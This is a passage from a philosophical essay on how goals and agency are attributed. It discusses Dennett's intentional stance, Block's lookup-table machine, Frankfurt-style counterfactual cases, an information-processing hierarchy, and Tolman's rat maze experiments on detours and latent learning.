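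Dennett had already used this kind of reasoning in 1971 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted laws linking stimuli to responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food, and then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of bodily movements, it would take four steps and miss the bar. Dennett expected it to take a fifth step. One could reply that the mouse had learned to push the bar down, using whatever movements that required. But Dennett then imagined training a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, and showing him two equal lines with arrowheads that make one look longer. The man would presumably choose the one that looked longer, so to predict his choice we need to know what he believes as well as what he has learned to bring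 about.

The Martian argument does not show that we must attribute beliefs to everything that reaches one outcome by many routes. A marble reaches the bottom of its bowl from countless starting points, and we can describe all of these routes briefly in physical terms by saying that the marble loses energy until it settles at the lowest point. We have no comparably short physical description of all the ways to order shares.

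### Bar codes and noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this idea of a short description more precise. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so that the picture shows five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, because each dot is either black or white, but stating the rule takes far fewer.

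If a fraction p of the dots, scattered at random, have the wrong colour, we can still describe the picture exactly by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. The most efficient list takes about 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits on average.

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

With a quarter of the dots wrong, the rule plus its exceptions is still more than 100 bits shorter than the full list, assuming the rule takes a few dozen bits. With half of them wrong, the rule saves nothing, and the bars have disappeared. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. For many purposes we don't need the exceptions. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, someone who bets on the colour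 of each dot using the rule alone will win three times out of four.

Dennett applied this to belief using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Mathematicians have proved that a pattern of cells in this grid can act as a general-purpose computer, so one could be made to play chess. Anybody could predict such a pattern perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. But someone who knew which cells stood for which moves could predict most of what it would do by working out White's best move. This avoids an enormous calculation at a small risk of error, since the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break it. Even though nothing in this world is hidden and its physics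 is trivial, a complete physical prediction could still leave out the fact that something is playing chess.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

Intentional systems are supposed to be rational, but people often aren't. Stephen Stich pressed this objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), which reprints a paper from the early 1980s. A boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change. According to Dennett, when someone doesn't act as we predicted, we first look for a missing piece of information or an unexpected goal. But Stich supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Psychologists also study mistakes in reasoning, and their hypotheses would make no sense if beliefs had to be rational.

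Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The stricter one is to insist on the ideal and say that descriptions in terms of belief fail when people contradict themselves. Dennett compared this with a group of poor chess players who make three illegal moves in an average game without anyone noticing. We wouldn't say they are playing a different game whose rules allow three illegal moves. The softer reply is to start from the ideal, allow for particular weaknesses, such as a bad memory, and choose whichever version best predicts the person's behaviour.

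Stich preferred the softer reply, but it still measures people against an ideal of rationality, which he thought we would do better without. In his own account, we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, which is why we readily accept that the boy got his sum wrong but don't accept Otto's excuse. Otto is an imaginary factory worker who has memorised the order to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. He sees the light, remembers the order, and says that it just never occurred to him to evacuate anybody. Stich also doubted that evolution makes creatures rational enough for Dennett's purposes. An animal that falls ill once after eating something and then avoids everything that looks like it will have many false beliefs about food, but it may well outlive a more careful reasoner.

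Dennett conceded that we use plenty of practical knowledge about human weaknesses, but he maintained that we add it to a framework of what people ought to believe. His account of patterns supports this, because a pattern can be real despite many exceptions. The boy's behaviour fits the pattern of someone who wants to give the right change, apart from his mistake, which counts as noise. For people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett defended what he called a milder sort of realism. There may be no fact about exactly what such a person believes, but the breakdown of the pattern is an objective fact.

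This is a reasonable answer for an occasional slip, but it works less well for predictable mistakes. If the boy always forgets to carry the one, we can predict his wrong answers, and calling them noise would ignore that pattern. McCarthy had noticed that an alarm clock that runs slow is still easy to predict without opening it, and that we can often predict human failures from false beliefs or the stubborn pursuit of a minor goal. Similarly, a frog that fails to get out from under a jar may still want air, but when we test it for agency, we should say beforehand which failures we would put down to its limitations. Otherwise we could explain away any result.

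### Is the pattern all there is?

Another complaint was that Dennett's account treats beliefs as convenient fictions. This would make it a form of instrumentalism, the view that a theory is a tool for making predictions and that the things it mentions need not exist. Dennett had described beliefs as abstractions, like centres of gravity. Stich doubted that we could hold people responsible for their actions if their beliefs corresponded to nothing of interest in their heads. He noted that Dennett himself thought it would be unsettling to discover that some people were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich argued that this shouldn't be unsettling if having beliefs is just being predictable from the intentional stance.

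Dennett answered the charge of instrumentalism by placing his view between two extremes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better. Dennett thought both went beyond the evidence. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in human affairs, but those patterns don't yield reliable predictions, whereas we constantly and successfully predict what people will do from their beliefs.

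He also argued that his view allows beliefs to have effects. A sign saying "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by will understand it. Changing what they take the sign to mean affects the size of the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. By Dennett's account, an experimenter who shows this has identified a cause by the ordinary method of changing one thing at a time.

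However, he accepted that two incompatible interpretations of the same person might be equally good. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The theories agree about most things but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. Each theory is right in some of these cases, and neither man can find a way to improve his own. Dennett held that both patterns would then be real, and that there would be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was really Ella's.

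An experimenter could try to decide between the two theories by putting Ella in situations where they disagree, and in many cases one of them would then predict her behaviour consistently better. Dennett claims only that this need not always happen. His mild realism is a good answer to the charge that beliefs are fictions, since the success of each theory is a fact about Ella. It doesn't resolve the problem of the puppets, because their behaviour would also show a real pattern, and the beliefs behind it may be the Martians'.

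### Food by any route

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with Dennett about a good deal but thought he was too quick to count the thermostat as an intentional system. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) argued that a chemical explanation of an animal's movements would be deeper and more exact than one based on its beliefs and desires, so we should use the latter only if it groups together behaviour that chemistry would not. He called this the unity condition.

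Suppose that whenever a sea creature detects a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. One kind of stimulus leads to one kind of movement, and we gain nothing by adding that the creature wants food. Another animal runs after a smell, swims towards a sound, and climbs or kills on other occasions. These stimuli and movements have nothing in common physically, but each movement was a way for the animal to get food in that situation. This gives us a reason to say that the animal wants food, and we can predict that it will go after a rabbit even if we can't say how. A thermostat gives us no such reason, because a single mechanism closes its switch under a single condition.

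Bennett also used the condition to work out what an animal's goal is. Suppose an animal snaps up flies and sometimes a fly-sized piece of bark that blows past. It may want flies and sometimes mistake bark for them, or it may want small dark things. If it catches flies in several other ways but ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have grounds for saying that it wants flies and took the bark by mistake.

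Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, did not object to these examples but did not think they marked out a class of genuine intentional systems. He wrote that one theorist will see a single concept of food where another sees shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. A perfect intentional system would do the appropriate thing in any new circumstances, but there are no such systems, just as there are no frictionless bearings. People, animals and machines only approximate that ideal to varying degrees.

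Bennett had already granted that the condition is a matter of degree, so he and Dennett disagree less than they seem to, mainly about whether to count the systems at the bottom of the scale. Bennett's condition is still more useful to an experimenter because it specifies what to vary, namely the signs of food and the movements needed to get it. The test is whether the animal still ends up eating. The statement that the animal will find a way to get food doesn't have to be lengthened for each new case, as a list of reflexes does, but it is better than the list only if it also predicts cases not yet listed.

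### Situations that nobody has tried

Bennett asked what entitles us to make such predictions. If we have seen an animal run, swim, climb and kill for its food, why should we expect it to dig when it has evidence of food underground, but evidence of a kind we haven't seen it use before? Bennett gave two reasons, and Dennett agreed with both. The first is that evolution preserved the mechanisms that fed the animal's ancestors, so it is no coincidence that the animal has many of them, and it may well have others that we haven't seen at work. The second is that the animal may have learned from experience that digging gets it food.

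Whether we need such reasons depends on how we read the definition of an intentional system. If the stance only has to fit what a system actually does, both mice in the T-shaped maze qualify as long as the cheese stays on the right, even the mouse that turns right out of habit.

Dennett's own examples call for the stricter reading, in which the predictions must also hold in situations that have not arisen. His argument about the stockbroker depends on orders that nobody placed, and his argument against Skinner depends on where the mouse would go if someone moved the bar. Dennett also said that we hesitate more to ascribe beliefs when behaviour is less adaptable. When a newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, we say that it "believes" this is its mother, with quotation marks to show our hesitation.

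The stricter reading can't require success in every possible situation, because no system would meet that standard. A chess computer will go on calculating its next move while the building burns down, and Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial". It makes more sense to specify the range of situations in which a system behaves as if it had a certain goal. Even a long record of success inside that range doesn't show that the success will continue outside it, unless we also know something about how the system came to be as it is or how it works. Dennett compared explaining behaviour by assuming intelligence to taking out a loan that one can repay only by finding the mechanism. An experimenter who knows the mechanism can also work out where the pattern is likely to stop. Some philosophers, including Ned Block, think the mechanism matters for another reason. Block imagined a machine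 that gives a sensible reply in every situation by looking it up in a table.

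## The lookup table, the puppet and the prevented agent

Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, so it has all the counterfactual behaviour an interviewer could test for. But Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster. A similar machine that could get past every obstacle between it and its food would be an agent if agency consists in counterfactual behaviour, but it might not be one if such behaviour is only a sign of agency.

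The case for saying that agency consists in it begins with the word "because":

1. To act for a goal is to act because the action serves that goal.
2. If a system acts because the action serves the goal, it would have acted differently had something else served the goal instead.
3. So a system that would have done the same thing whatever served the goal is not acting for that goal.

This makes counterfactual behaviour necessary for agency, but not sufficient. To conclude that agency is nothing more than counterfactual behaviour, we also need the converse:

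4. Any system that would do whatever served the goal, in a wide enough range of circumstances, is acting for that goal.

### What "because" has to mean

Acting for a goal means, roughly, acting because the action serves it. But nothing the explorer does serves the goal of reaching a city that doesn't exist, so we have to say that he acts because his actions seem to him to serve it. If a system is too simple for things to seem any way to it, we can refer instead to signs that usually go with success. The torpedo turns left because the noise is louder on the left, which usually means a ship is there.

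"Because" can also refer to the past. Suppose mouse A, which turns right out of habit, formed the habit when right turns led to cheese. In one sense it turns right because this serves the goal of eating, yet it would still turn right if the cheese were on the left. Statement 2 is false on this reading, so the argument works only if "because" refers to what guides the action now, not the history that produced the habit. This restriction also excludes many products of evolution. Dennett's duckling follows the first moving thing it sees because this kept its ancestors close to their mothers, but it will follow a person just as readily.

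### A machine made of conversations

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A machine passes if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block turned this test into the best definition of conversational intelligence he could find, and then attacked it. He defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This includes remarks that nobody ever makes, so the definition, like statement 4, is about counterfactual behaviour.

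In Block's counterexample, a team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because people type at a limited speed, so an hour of typing can produce only finitely many strings of letters. The programmers keep the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. In a neater version, the programmers store one reply to each possible opening remark, one to each remark that might follow, and so on, like the branches of a tree. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

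The machine would also have to store timings, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would become suspicious if both answers came equally quickly.

Block argued that the same method could run a whole body. He imagined Martians whose eyes see the world as a series of pictures made of black and white dots. With a fixed number of dots and a fixed number of pictures per second, a Martian can see only finitely many sequences of pictures in a lifetime. Programmers could therefore store a movement for each sequence in a table, and do the same for the other senses. A robot frog built this way would swim down and out from under James's jar. If someone sealed the rim and made a hole in the side, the frog would find the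 hole, because the table would have an entry for that too.

### How fast the table grows

A table for the T-shaped maze needs only two entries, one for cheese on the left and one for cheese on the right. Each further yes-or-no fact that might matter, such as whether a door is open, doubles the number of entries. Ten such facts in all require 1,024 entries, and three hundred require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). The one-line rule "go where the cheese is" can replace the whole table, provided that something in the mouse can locate the cheese and find a route to it.

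The number of possible conversations grows even faster. If the interrogator could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, the tree would need 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. Block used an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. At a hundred sentences an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, but it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the interrogator types fifty of the sentences.

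Dennett objected to the machine on these grounds at a 1978 conference, in his response to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed counting sensible responses as intelligence only if the system produces them without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. He was just as dismissive of a later variant of the machine, which he called a "fantastic being" in a passage that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *GAZP vs. GLUT*.

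Block replied that a definition of intelligence has to be true of every conceivable case, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head. He also pointed out that Dennett's amendment is a condition on what happens inside the system, so accepting it means accepting that behaviour isn't enough. And he thought it was unclear whether the amendment requires a system only to postpone the explosion until the test is over, which a well-compressed table might do, or to avoid it altogether, which human brains might not do.

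Block's reply succeeds against a definition, but it gives us no reason to doubt that a real frog is an agent. No frog's brain could hold an entry for every container in every position, so if frogs escape from many kinds of container they have never met, something other than a complete table must be guiding them. A more practical worry is that a table small enough to build might pass a narrow test with a lenient examiner. Block noted that a machine might need to handle only the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified form of the language, and that it would only have to do as well as people who misread questions and get bored.

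### The programmers' goals

Block thought that all the intelligence in the machine's conversation belonged to the people who wrote it. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers can say which colleague thought of it. Block compared this to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliant games, but the grandmasters thought of the moves. Similarly, we could say that the robot frog swims round the rim only because a programmer foresaw the jar and worked out how to escape from it. But Block allowed that if programmers built in general methods of learning and solving problems, the machine's intelligence would be its own.

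But the programmers' role can't fully explain why Block considered the machine unintelligent. In a footnote, he imagined the same machine arising by cosmic accident and judged it just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

The accidental machine is an even better counterexample to statement 4 than the original. When a programmer has filled in the table, each movement helps the robot frog to get air because the programmer chose it for that purpose. In the accidental table, every entry is right by coincidence. The accidental frog would do whatever served the goal in all circumstances, but it would never act *because* the action served the goal, which is what statement 1 requires. If "because" meant only a reliable match between circumstances and movements, a large enough coincidence would be a purpose, which is hard to believe.

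McDermott questioned Block's verdict in another way. Programmers often speed up software by computing answers in advance. For example, a program that multiplies pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 can calculate each product on request or look it up among 10,000 stored answers. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table that gave the same replies. McDermott argued that anyone who would credit the model with mental states should credit the table with them too, so we can't dismiss the table's intelligence without further argument.

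He is right that a table need not be a collection of tricks, and that its origin may explain why its entries fit together. But a conversion that preserves every answer may not preserve everything else. A printed multiplication table gives the right product even though the reader doesn't multiply anything. McDermott and Block disagree about whether a table could keep the mental states of the model it came from.

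### The body run from Mars

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a body that looks human but has radio equipment in its skull instead of a brain. The radio sends signals from the senses to a computer on Mars. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do, given any history and any current stimulation, and it sends instructions back to the muscles. If someone locks the kitchen door, the body goes round through the garden. The body would do whatever a person would do in any situation, but Peacocke thought it was a marionette with no beliefs or desires of its own.

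The distance to Mars doesn't make the puppet a marionette. In *Where Am I?*, Dennett tells a story in which he has to recover a device whose radiation harms only brain tissue. Surgeons remove his brain, keep it in Houston and connect it to his body by radio, with a pair of tiny transceivers for each severed nerve, so no information is lost. The man who goes to fetch the device still seems to be an agent, although his brain is somewhere else.

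Peacocke's computer also works from a list, so it raises the same doubts as Block's machine. We can separate the two problems by replacing the computer with a living Martian who steers the body from Mars for her own purposes. Now there is clearly an agent, but it doesn't seem to be the body. An experimenter could confirm this by bribing the Martian. If the body in London turns round, although nothing in London has changed, its movements were serving her goals.

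This experiment would not work on Block's programmers, because bribing them after they have finished the table would change nothing. As Block noted, a person speaking through a two-way radio has to hear the questions to answer them, whereas the programmers never learn what the interrogator asked. The claim that the agency lies elsewhere is therefore more convincing for the Martian, who is pursuing her goals as she steers, than for programmers who may have died years ago.

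A person can also operate a robot without supplying its goals. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine a robot that sends signals from its eyes and ears to a room in Dallas, where a man called Tex follows a book of instructions and types responses that control the robot. Tex knows no Chinese, but the book is detailed enough to be a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that the book, the robot, the radio and parts of Tex's brain together make up somebody else, whom they call Lin. She may believe she is entering Kowloon, even if Tex has never heard of the place.

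If they are right, a defender of statement 4 can reply to the puppet case that the counterfactuals do reveal an agent, but one larger than the body we were watching. The body might be one person's tool or part of a person such as Lin, and no experiment on the body alone could tell us which.

### Agents that could not do otherwise

Statement 2 also has problems. A completely paralysed woman may want to leave a burning room, but she will stay where she is whether the door is on her left or her right. She can't move, so her behaviour doesn't depend on what would serve her goal.

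Agency is a capacity, and the paralysed woman presumably hasn't lost all of it. This is a problem for the reply that an argument about what it takes to act for a goal doesn't apply to her because she isn't acting at the moment. Block dealt with paralysis by distinguishing dispositions from capacities. A system's disposition is what it will do in response to each input, while its capacity is what it will do in response to an input if certain internal conditions are also met. The paralysed woman has no disposition to go to the door, but she would go to it if her nerves and muscles worked.

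We have to limit which internal conditions we may change, or everything will count as having every capacity. Block's example was Jimmy Carter, who could have borne children if surgeons had given him a womb, but did not therefore have the capacity to bear them. One of James's iron filings would go round the card if it had legs and a brain, but we learn nothing about the filing from that. Repairing the woman's nerves is different because it doesn't change whatever in her would choose the door.

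Philosophers of science have studied similar problems with dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. The foam *masks* the disposition, just as paralysis masks the woman's tendency to go to the door. C. B. Martin described another kind of case in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). A wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. But suppose a device cuts off the current as soon as anything touches the wire. Then no test will show that the wire was live, although it was until someone tested it. Martin used the name "electro-fink" for a device that does the reverse and makes a dead wire live whenever something touches it. Philosophers now call a disposition *finkish* if the conditions that ought to reveal it would make it disappear.

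Tests of agency can go wrong in both of Martin's ways, because the experimenter's intervention can change what it was supposed to measure. An animal on its way to some food may be able to go round a fence, but it will fail the detour test if the arrival of a person carrying a fence scares it so much that it no longer wants the food. In the opposite case, an empty tram rolls along its track towards the depot. If anything blocks the line, an alarm wakes an operator, who steers the tram there by another route. Blocking the line would make the tram look like an agent, although nothing was steering it before the alarm went off.

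In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action, and who is ready to force him if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible, although he could not have avoided the action.

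A version with the mouse bears directly on statement 2. Mouse B turns towards the cheese, but someone has fitted its brain with a device that makes it turn right whenever it is about to turn left. Today the cheese is on the right, so the mouse goes right to get it and the device does nothing. If the cheese had been on the left, the device would have made the mouse go right anyway. Its counterfactual behaviour is like that of a mouse with an unbreakable habit of turning right, even though today it is going for the cheese.

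### The mechanism actually at work

The usual reply is to hold fixed the mechanism that produces the actual behaviour and ask what it would do in other circumstances. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a version of this for moral responsibility in the 1990s. Today the mouse's own perception and desire move it to the right while the device stays idle. If the cheese had been on the left and there had been no device, the same perception and desire would have moved the mouse left. Statement 2 should therefore say that the *mechanism* would have produced a different action if something else had served the goal.

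This revision also deals with the other cases. Paralysis and fences switch the mechanism off or stop it from having its usual effect, whereas the tram's alarm brings in a mechanism that wasn't active before. An experimenter can sometimes apply the revised test by removing the interference, such as by disconnecting the device before moving the cheese or putting up the fence while the animal is asleep.

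But we then need to know where one mechanism ends and another begins. If the mechanism includes the device, the mouse would never go left. If we define the mechanism as whatever happens in the mouse's brain when it sees cheese on the right, the mechanism can't respond to cheese on the left, because that would involve a different mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza relied on our intuitions about clear cases rather than a general rule. The mouse is a clear case, because someone added the device later and we could remove it without harming the mouse's ability to find cheese. In a brain whose parts all developed together, it may be much harder to say which parts belong to the mechanism.

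### A definition, a sign or a clue

The lookup table and the idle device are compatible with three views of what the tests show. One is that counterfactual behaviour constitutes agency, so that a system with the right responses is an agent by definition, whatever is inside it. Anyone who holds this view has to accept Block's robot as an agent, even the version that came about by accident, and has to explain Frankfurt's mouse without appealing to its inner mechanism. Dennett came close to this view when he said that any system we can predict well enough from the intentional stance is a believer, but his condition about exponential explosion departs from it.

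Another view is that agency consists in a certain inner organisation, and that counterfactual behaviour is evidence of it. Block held this kind of view about intelligence, although he could say little about the organisation except that it must be richer than searching a list. He didn't think it had to resemble ours, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent because they processed information very differently. To treat behaviour as evidence in this way, we need only the modest assumption that, among systems that can really exist, broad success usually comes from the right kind of organisation. Some recent theorems similarly link robust behaviour to an inner model of the world.

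A more cautious view is that behaviour is evidence only if we also know something about the mechanism. This matters more when the maker could have stored many of the right responses or knew the tests in advance. Suppose a toy robot might face any of 1,000 maze layouts, and its maker has stored the correct routes for 200 of them. If we pick ten layouts at random and the robot solves them all, we can almost rule out that it is just looking up stored routes, because the chance that all ten were among the 200 is about 0.2¹⁰, or one in ten million. But if the maker stored 900 routes, the chance is about 0.35. And if we used ten standard layouts that the maker knew about in advance, a robot with a ten-entry table would pass every time.

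The cautious view is right about the standard layouts, since we learn little from their results until we know how the maker prepared the robot. It goes too far if it means that behaviour is worthless as evidence unless we look inside. We learned a lot about the robot with 200 stored routes by testing it on ten random layouts, without opening it. Bennett, too, was willing to predict what an animal would do without a diagram of its nerves, provided that evolution or learning had shaped it.

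### Measuring how a system processes information

In a recent neuroscience paper, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that it is circular to define agency by outward behaviour and then use outward behaviour to detect it. They agree that counterfactuals matter, since the best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency when its body can't carry out its intentions. But they also want to measure how the system transforms the information it receives.

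Kagan and colleagues divide systems into three classes. A Class I system, such as an amplifier that triples every signal, has no memory, and its output depends only on its current input. In Class II, the output also depends on earlier inputs, but the rule for combining them stays the same. A Class III system changes its own rule in response to what it has done. For example, suppose an amplifier starts by passing on signals unchanged, but halves its amplification after any output above 5. Given a steady signal of 8, it puts out 8 the first time and 4 from then on. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to that class doesn't guarantee agency.

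By this standard Block's machine is not an agent, because it remembers the conversation but always uses that memory in the same way. But the boundary between the top two classes depends on how we describe a system. We could say that the amplifier changes its rule, or that it follows one fixed rule and remembers its current level of amplification. Kagan and colleagues face the same choice with their example of Class II, the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. They treat the changing resistance as memory and the equations that govern it as a fixed rule. However, fixed equations also govern their Class III device, a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity.

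To tell the classes apart, Kagan and colleagues fed a regularly varying signal into simulated devices and plotted the output against the input. The Class I device produced fixed straight lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which revealed its memory, while the self-adjusting memristor's loop slowly drifted. These measurements are useful, but they record how a system responds to inputs that an experimenter has chosen. A table that listed the right output for every sequence of inputs would produce the same drifting loop. Measurements of this kind therefore can't expose a lookup table any better than a conversation can, and someone would have to look at the system's parts to find it.

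Kagan and colleagues present their Class I device as a thermostat, which they say merely reacts, but the one they simulated switches on and off on a timetable, regardless of its input. A real thermostat responds to the room's temperature, which its own boiler changes. The simulation leaves out this feedback loop, which is what made people wonder whether a thermostat has a goal.

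## Rats with a blocked alley or no food

Psychologists who studied rats in mazes in the 1920s and 1930s faced a practical version of the lookup-table problem. A hungry rat that runs through the same maze every day gradually stops making wrong turns and goes straight to the food. It may have learned only a list of responses, such as turning left at the first corner and right at the second, or it may know where the food is and choose its turns accordingly. Rats of either kind behave alike until something in the maze changes, as the two mice in the T-shaped maze do.

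Many American psychologists thought that learning strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. On this view, the sight and smell of one corner set off a turn, which brings the rat to the next corner, and so on to the end of the maze. Some thought that frequent use strengthened a connection, and others that it grew stronger only when food soon followed. Edward Tolman, who ran a rat laboratory at Berkeley, compared this picture to a telephone switchboard. He thought a rat's brain was more like a map room, and in 1948 he wrote that rats form "cognitive maps". Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this should not be read as Tolman's break with behaviourism. Tolman did tie his maps to behaviour. A narrow map covers little more than one path to the food, while a broad one also covers the surroundings, and he wrote that the difference appears only when something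 in the environment changes.

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had already used detours on Tenerife during the First World War to study intelligence in chimpanzees. He blocked the direct route to something the animal wanted, but left the goal, the obstacle and the way round visible. A rat in a maze usually can't see the whole layout, so to find a detour it has to use what it has learned.

### Three paths and two barriers

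In 1930 Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested rats in a raised maze with three paths from a junction to a food box. Path 1 was the shortest and Path 3 the longest. Path 2 joined Path 1 partway along, so the two shared their final stretch. Path 3 reached the food separately.

*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) reconstructed the procedure for a computer simulation. The maze measures about 1.2 by 1.55 metres, and training takes 14 days, with 12 runs a day. On the first day the rat has to take each path once and then has nine free runs, in which it comes to prefer Path 1. From the second day, on ten of the twelve daily runs, a barrier closes Path 1 before Path 2 joins it. The rat meets the barrier, goes back to the junction and learns to take Path 2. On the fifteenth day the experimenter replaces this barrier with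 one in the stretch that Paths 1 and 2 share.

A rat that has learned only a list of responses should now take Path 2. For thirteen days it has usually found food by turning back from a barrier and taking Path 2, where it has never met a barrier. But a rat that knows Paths 1 and 2 merge should take Path 3, since the new barrier blocks both of the others. Tolman and Honzik's rats tended to take Path 3.

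In 1991 the psychologist Ciancia found serious problems with this experiment's methods and careless reporting of details such as the number of runs. But Dove and Thompson had repeated the experiment in 1943 without its worst flaws and got the same result (Bouchekioua, Molet and Craddock, 2010, *Tolman et le Conditionnement Pavlovien*).

Bouchekioua and his colleagues accept the result but doubt that a map is needed to explain it. They compare it to sensory preconditioning. If a tone regularly comes before a light, and the light later comes before a shock, an animal may start to fear the tone, although the tone never came before a shock. In the maze, Path 2 regularly came before the shared stretch, and the shared stretch now leads to a barrier. The rat may therefore avoid Path 2 through a chain of associations. Such a chain is more than a list of responses, because it includes what comes after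 what, but it doesn't need the distances or directions that a map would have.

Rats also fail at similar tasks. Singer, Abroms and Zentall (2006), in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats*, trained rats in a maze with three arms, with food at the end of the middle arm and one side arm. The experimenters then closed the entrances to the side arms and opened two new alleys from the end of the middle arm to the ends of the side arms. When all the arms looked alike, ten rats chose the alley to the usual food 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. For another twenty rats, the experimenters lined one side arm with sheet metal and the other with wire mesh. Fifteen of these rats chose correctly on their first test, although they couldn't see the linings from the choice point. The first group therefore seems to have failed because the arms were hard to tell apart during training.

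Brain damage can also make rats worse at finding detours without removing their goal. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* describes an experiment by Winocur and colleagues on rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory. The rats had learned their way around an environment two weeks before the operation that caused the damage. When the experimenters added a barrier, intact rats readily switched to the next best route. The damaged rats often made mistakes, some of which persisted for days, but they still moved purposefully towards the goal. If we had scored only whether they took the best detour, we might have concluded that they were no longer trying to reach the goal.

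### Ten days without food

An experimenter can also test what a rat has learned about routes without blocking any, by giving the rat a new reason to use them. Hugh Blodgett, also at Berkeley, did this in 1929 with a six-unit maze, which his rats ran once a day. One group found food at the end every time. A second group found none there until the seventh day, and on the first six days ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. A third group first found food in the maze on the third day.

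The second and third groups kept entering blind alleys and showed little improvement until they found food. Their errors dropped sharply over the next few days. Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a 14-unit maze.

| Food at the end of the maze | Errors before day 11 | Errors after day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Fell steadily | Stayed low |
| Never | Little improvement | Little improvement |
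| From day 11 onwards | Little improvement | Fell suddenly |

The rats in the last group did not know about the food until they reached it on day 11, so it could not guide their runs until day 12. If learning happened only when food strengthened a connection, they would have had to learn most of the maze from one meal. That meal came after a run with many wrong turns, and it should have strengthened some of those too. More likely, the rats had learned much of the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it until they found food. Blodgett called this latent learning.

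Even a careful observer could not have discovered this by watching the unrewarded rats for ten days. A rat that knows where the blind alleys are but has no reason to hurry may enter them as often as a rat that doesn't know. As with Dennett's man under the tree, the experimenters had to assume a desire before they could infer a belief, and they could rely on the rats wanting the food.

However, the runs without food may still have brought a small reward, because the experimenter took the rat out of the maze at the end. Perhaps this reward had already built weak habits of turning the correct way, and the food only made the rats act on them with more energy. An experiment by Spence and Lippitt at the University of Iowa makes this explanation less convincing. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. During training the rats were neither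 hungry nor thirsty, and their only reward for a run was to join other rats in a cage. Each rat made two runs a day to each side for seven days.

The experimenters then made some rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty rats right. Extra energy might make a rat run faster, but it would not send hungry and thirsty rats in opposite directions when both had practised the two turns equally often. Their choices depended on what they needed and what they had learned about each arm. Devaluation tests use the same logic in reverse by making an outcome less attractive after training.

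### A short cut past a lamp

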